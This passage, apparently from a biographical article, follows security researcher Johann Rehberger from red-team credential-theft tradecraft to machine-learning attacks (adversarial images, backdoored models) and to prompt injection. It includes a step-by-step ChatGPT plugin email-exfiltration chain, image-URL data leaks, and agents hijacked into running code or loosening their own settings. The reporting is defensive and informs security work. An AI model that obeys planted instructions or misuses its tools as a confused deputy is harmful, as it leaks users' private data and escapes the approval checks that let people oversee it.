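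Chapters 7 and 8 are about finding credentials. Chapter 7 covers passwords left in files and source code, including how an attacker can find them quickly with the computer's own search index. Chapter 8 covers places that are harder to search, such as a running program's memory, log files and text in images. It also describes "pass the cookie", the technique from Rehberger's first blog post, and fake login windows that trick people into typing their passwords.

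Chapter 9 covers the features in many office programs and browsers that let other software control them, which companies use to automate dull tasks. An attacker who has taken over a computer can use the same features to search someone's email or watch their browsing, without installing much that security software would recognise. The chapter is dated in places, since one of the browsers it covers is Internet Explorer, which Microsoft retired in 2022.

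The last three chapters cover defence. Chapter 10 shows testers how to lock down their own machines and get an alert when someone logs in. Chapter 11 explains how to set traps, such as a file that looks like a valuable key and raises an alarm when anyone opens it. Chapter 12 introduces the monitoring tools that blue teams use, so that a red team can monitor its own computers and understand what a blue team sees. Attack manuals don't usually spend this much space on protecting the attackers, but it fits Rehberger's concern about intruders who target red teams.

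### Reception

The book has few independent reviews and no substantial published criticism of its argument, so its influence on how companies run red teams is hard to judge.

Red teams still face the problems the book dealt with. At the BSidesLV security conference in Las Vegas, the talk *You've Gained +2 Perception!* (2023) presented a new maturity model for red teams, partly to help them show leadership that they were capable. Rehberger had warned about such models, but people were evidently still developing them. In *A smarter way to measure red team impact*, updated in February 2026, security staff at the software company Adobe wrote that many security leaders still found the value of red teaming hard to measure.

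## The turn to machine learning and language models, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Rehberger took online courses in machine learning, including one by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, and on 1 September he began writing about the subject. He then built Husky AI, a small system that he could attack. It checked whether a picture uploaded by a user contained a husky, a joke borrowed from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*. In the Embrace The Red post *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*, he called it a "playground application".

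### Building and attacking Husky AI

The programmer of such a system supplies labelled pictures rather than writing rules about what a husky looks like. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers (about 3.3 million in Rehberger's final version) until its answers mostly match the labels. Rehberger explained in Embrace The Red's *Husky AI* that he used Bing's image search to collect about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 of other things, including people and other dogs. He set some aside to test the model on pictures it hadn't been trained on.

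His first model had a single layer and was right 62% of the time, which he "thought was good already". About 70% of his pictures showed something other than a husky, so if the test pictures had the same mix, a program that always answered "not a husky" would have been right more often.

He moved on to a convolutional network, which passes small filters over a picture to pick out features. Some of the filters seemed to respond to pointy ears. The network's accuracy reached the mid-70 percent range. He then used image augmentation, having the training program randomly crop, flip and rotate the pictures to get more training examples from a small collection, and accuracy rose to about 84%.

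Rehberger noted possible attacks as he built the system, such as slipping bad pictures into the training set. In the Embrace The Red post *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he applied his usual threat modelling to the whole system.

In the first attack in Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, Rehberger generated images until the model wrongly identified one as a husky. He compared this to fuzzing, an old testing method that feeds a program odd input until something breaks. A week later he took a photo of a plush rabbit, another Shadowbunny, and wanted to alter it until the model identified it as a husky. The model gave the original photo well under a 1% chance of being one. An attacker can do this by working out which way to change each pixel to raise the husky score, then making many tiny changes at once. The result may still look like a rabbit to a person.

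Researchers had known for years about these altered images, called adversarial examples, but they were a new kind of problem for someone from ordinary security. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by finding and correcting the faulty line of code, but Husky AI's weakness was in what the model had learned.

Rehberger also tried backdooring the model. A backdoored model works normally until the input contains a mark the attacker has chosen, such as a coloured dot in the corner of a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. This problem is specific to machine learning, because the hidden behaviour is spread across millions of numbers and a reviewer could read all the code without finding it. But the attacker first has to change the training pictures or the model file, which requires an ordinary failure of access control.

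Stealing the model file is an even more ordinary attack. The thief copies a valuable file from a badly protected computer, much as they would copy a customer database. Machine learning matters mainly for what the thief can do next, such as testing altered images on their own copy without anyone noticing. The series also covered repudiation, a problem far older than Husky AI, in which someone can deny an action because nobody kept proper logs.

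### Back to ordinary hacking

Rehberger published twenty posts on machine learning in under three months, ending with an index of the series on 26 November 2020, and then mostly stopped writing about the subject. wunderwuzzi's list of posts tagged "red" has 35 entries from 8 December 2020 to 25 January 2023, and only three are about machine learning. wunderwuzzi's separate list of Husky AI posts adds an October 2021 video about pictures that turn into different pictures when software shrinks them, bringing the total to four out of 36. Most of the others, such as the Offensive BPF series on Linux, dealt with the usual red-team subjects.

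In August 2021 he returned to Husky AI with Counterfit, a Microsoft tool that automates attacks on models. A year later he wrote about backdoors in pickle files, a Python format for saving data, including trained models. Opening a pickle file can run any code someone has put in it, so a person who opens a downloaded model may also run a stranger's code. Software developers already knew of this risk, but machine learning was exposing many new people to it.

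The third post was "GPT-3 and Phishing Attacks", from 11 April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT was released. GPT-3 was a large language model from OpenAI that could write fluent text on request. Phishing means tricking people with fraudulent messages, so the post was apparently about attackers using the model as a tool. Rehberger wasn't yet writing about attacks on language models themselves.

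### Prompt injection and untrusted output

Willison had written about prompt injection in September 2022 and compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form meant for something like a name. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison wanted a similar solution for language models but did not know whether it was possible. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already took instructions and input separately, and that attacks on it still worked.

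A language model receives everything as one run of text. The model behind an email assistant gets the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email together, and nothing reliably marks the email as material to read and not obey. Rehberger still described this as the basic problem ("It's all the same") in the interview that 1P_nick posted in August 2026.

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described in *Not what you've signed up for* how an attacker could remotely attack an application's users by putting instructions into content that the application was likely to fetch. In early discussions, people had assumed that the user would type the attack.

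Rehberger discussed this in Embrace The Red's *AI Injections*, published shortly before mid-April 2023, and credited Greshake's team. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, while in an indirect one, the injected instructions are in content the application reads. He distinguished both from most jailbreaks, which get the model to ignore its training and don't need to override a developer's prompt.

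His example was Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could discuss the web page open in a user's browser. He hid a line of tiny text in the post telling any AI that read it to reply only in emojis, and invited readers to try it. He didn't expect an easy fix, because he thought it would be very difficult to separate instructions from data in language models. He compared prompt injection to social engineering, where an attacker talks a person into doing something they shouldn't.

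By 15 April, Rehberger had built two language model applications, a command-line assistant called Yolo and a Discord chatbot. That day, in Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, he argued that developers should treat a model's output as untrusted, just like text from a stranger. If an application passes that output straight to a database or a command line, whoever influenced the output may control what happens there, a risk he described as "nothing new."

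Rehberger was more interested in links, which many chat programs fetch automatically to show a preview. If an attacker gets a chatbot to write a link to the attacker's server with a summary of the conversation in the address, the preview request sends that summary to the server without anyone clicking. Rehberger checked six services, including Slack, Signal and Microsoft Teams, and all of them fetched links this way.

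He thought the damage would probably be limited as long as no attacker-controlled text got into the chat. For riskier applications, he recommended giving the chatbot few permissions and having a person review its proposed actions. A second model could monitor the conversation for problems, but he warned that it would have the same weaknesses as the first.

### How a web page could steal an email

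All eight posts on wunderwuzzi's "red" list from 15 April to 11 June 2023 are about AI. The demonstrations were mostly harmless at first. In Embrace The Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, from 14 May, instructions at the end of a video's transcript got ChatGPT to tell jokes as a genie.

Plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, made the problem more serious. Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin without the user asking, which wasted a little time and money. He then looked for a plugin with access to private data and found one from Zapier, a company that connects online services such as email, file storage and Slack.

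He explained the resulting attack on 28 May in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The victim has ChatGPT read the page through a browsing plugin.
3. ChatGPT follows the instructions and uses the Zapier plugin to fetch the victim's latest email.
4. It summarises the email and adds the summary to the address of a page on the attacker's server.
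5. It opens that address, which delivers the summary to the attacker.

The victim has already given the Zapier plugin access to their email account, and ChatGPT can use the plugin, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the account. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. "Pass the cookie" also relies on access the victim has already set up. Anyone who can add text to the web page could plant the instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to own the page.

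Willison (2023) wrote on 19 May that this was the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such actions. The confirmation also needed authentication, because otherwise an attacker might instruct ChatGPT to confirm.

OpenAI changed its guidance to say it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user. Rehberger felt "slightly responsible for this", but he didn't think OpenAI was enforcing the rule. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, the standard way to let one service act on a user's account at another. He tested a few of those 51 and found more that were vulnerable. He tested too few to estimate how common the problem was, but a working approval process should have caught the vulnerable ones.

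A related leak needed only one plugin, or none. ChatGPT displayed images by fetching them from whatever address the model gave, so an attacker could get the model to put private data in an image's address. The archived post *ChatGPT Plugins*, from 16 May, describes how a malicious website could use this to steal a conversation's history. Rehberger had told OpenAI about the flaw on 9 April, and OpenAI classed it as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. He shares the credit with Roman Samoilenko, whose description of the same leak Willison (2023) linked to on 14 April.

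OpenAI acted more than eight months after the report. On 19 December Rehberger demonstrated the theft live, with a consenting victim. The next morning he found that ChatGPT's web version had started checking an image's address before displaying it. He welcomed this as a step in the right direction in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, but small amounts of data could still leak and the iPhone app lacked the check. The check also applied only to images, so it did not stop one plugin from triggering another.

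Later that month he spoke at the CCC's congress. In his slides, *New Important Instructions* (2023), he started with a 2014 paper on adversarial examples and described machine learning as powerful but "very brittle". The altered rabbit and the stolen email are quite different attacks, but both depend on a model responding to input in a way its developers didn't intend.

### The Month of AI Bugs

Over the next two years, Rehberger found similar leaks in one product after another. GitHub fixed one in its coding assistant, Copilot Chat, and Anthropic fixed one in the iPhone app of its chatbot, Claude. But Elon Musk's company xAI asked him questions for weeks about flaws in its chatbot, Grok, then closed all his reports as "Informational", a label for reports that a company doesn't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. He published his findings in December 2024, and Willison thought xAI wasn't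 taking the problem seriously.

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report every day in a series called "The Month of AI Bugs". Many were about coding agents, programs that write software and run commands with little supervision. These agents make good targets because they read text from strangers, such as bug reports, on computers where programmers often keep passwords. He spent $500 testing one of them, Devin, and found it had no protection against prompt injections that made it run commands.

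In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) summarised the first fifteen reports, which covered products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and smaller companies. He called them "a fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread the problem still was. One report described an old-fashioned mistake in how an Anthropic program checked file locations, which another researcher, Elad Beber, had found independently.

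In the worst pattern, which Rehberger named the "AI Kill Chain", a prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, and the agent then uses its tools automatically. The automatic tool use matters most, because a person who must approve each action has a chance to stop the attack. In several products, though, an injection could get the agent to change its own settings and give itself more freedom.

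Some companies fixed the flaws, and two of the findings, in GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor, have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many other flaws remained unfixed after the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger gave the companies before publishing. Willison suspected that these were mostly cases where a fix would make the tool much less useful. That is a better explanation than neglect, but it is still worrying because it means that the companies were selling features that carried a security risk.

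In December 2025, Rehberger offered another explanation in an essay called "The Normalization of Deviance in AI". He had applied that idea to red and blue teams in his book, and now extended it to AI companies. He argued that when these companies let unreliable models take actions with real consequences and nothing goes wrong, they gradually drop the human checks. He wrote that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

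Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the danger is small if few criminals have tried, and that was changing. In the August 2026 interview, Rehberger cited a Google study that had found many websites carrying instructions aimed at AI agents. He also described Clinejection, a real attack in which an attacker could use the title of a GitHub bug report to hijack an AI agent. He had written about that kind of attack during the Month of AI Bugs.

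His post of 16 March 2026, "Agent Commander: Promptware-Powered Command and Control", discussed what an attacker might do after hijacking an agent. Promptware is text that works like malicious software once an AI application reads it. "Command and control" is the system an intruder uses to keep sending orders to computers they have taken over, and red teams have long used such systems. He had been working towards this since October 2024, when he used a web page to get Claude, which was operating a desktop computer, to download and run a program that gave him control of the machine. Anthropic had warned users that this could happen.

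He still worked on his older subjects occasionally. He updated his work on cookie theft in May 2024, and in January 2026 he wrote about forging login cookies for websites built with Next.js, a web framework.

### A dispute over Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that uses an automatic check to decide which actions to allow, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans from 14 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, Willison reported, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

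Later that month Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) pointed out that in a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the company regarded auto mode as a best-effort convenience and said that the real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Rehberger recommends the same precautions, so the two sides agree on most of the engineering. But Anthropic's answer is hard to reconcile with Wu's remark, and users could reasonably assume that a safety check switched on by default will protect them.

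A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters reasonably objected to calling this a prompt injection, since Claude never followed any malicious instructions. Willison agreed and described the problem as a "confused environment attack". The finding is no less serious, because the attacker can still run code on the victim's computer. It also shows a limit of filters that look for malicious instructions, which would have found none here.

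In the August interview, Rehberger advised companies to assume that a model "can output any text it wants and make any tool call it wants". He recommended running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that blocks dangerous actions whatever the model produces. He also recommended keeping passwords away from the model by having a separate program log in on its behalf. He considered filters less reliable than these controls. A sandbox also limits the harm from the model's own mistakes, although an agent with less access can do less useful work.

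He was fairly hopeful about the long run. He said that self-driving cars are probably already safer than human drivers, and that agents ought to become harder to trick than people. His reservation was that attackers, unlike roads, adapt their methods to the target.
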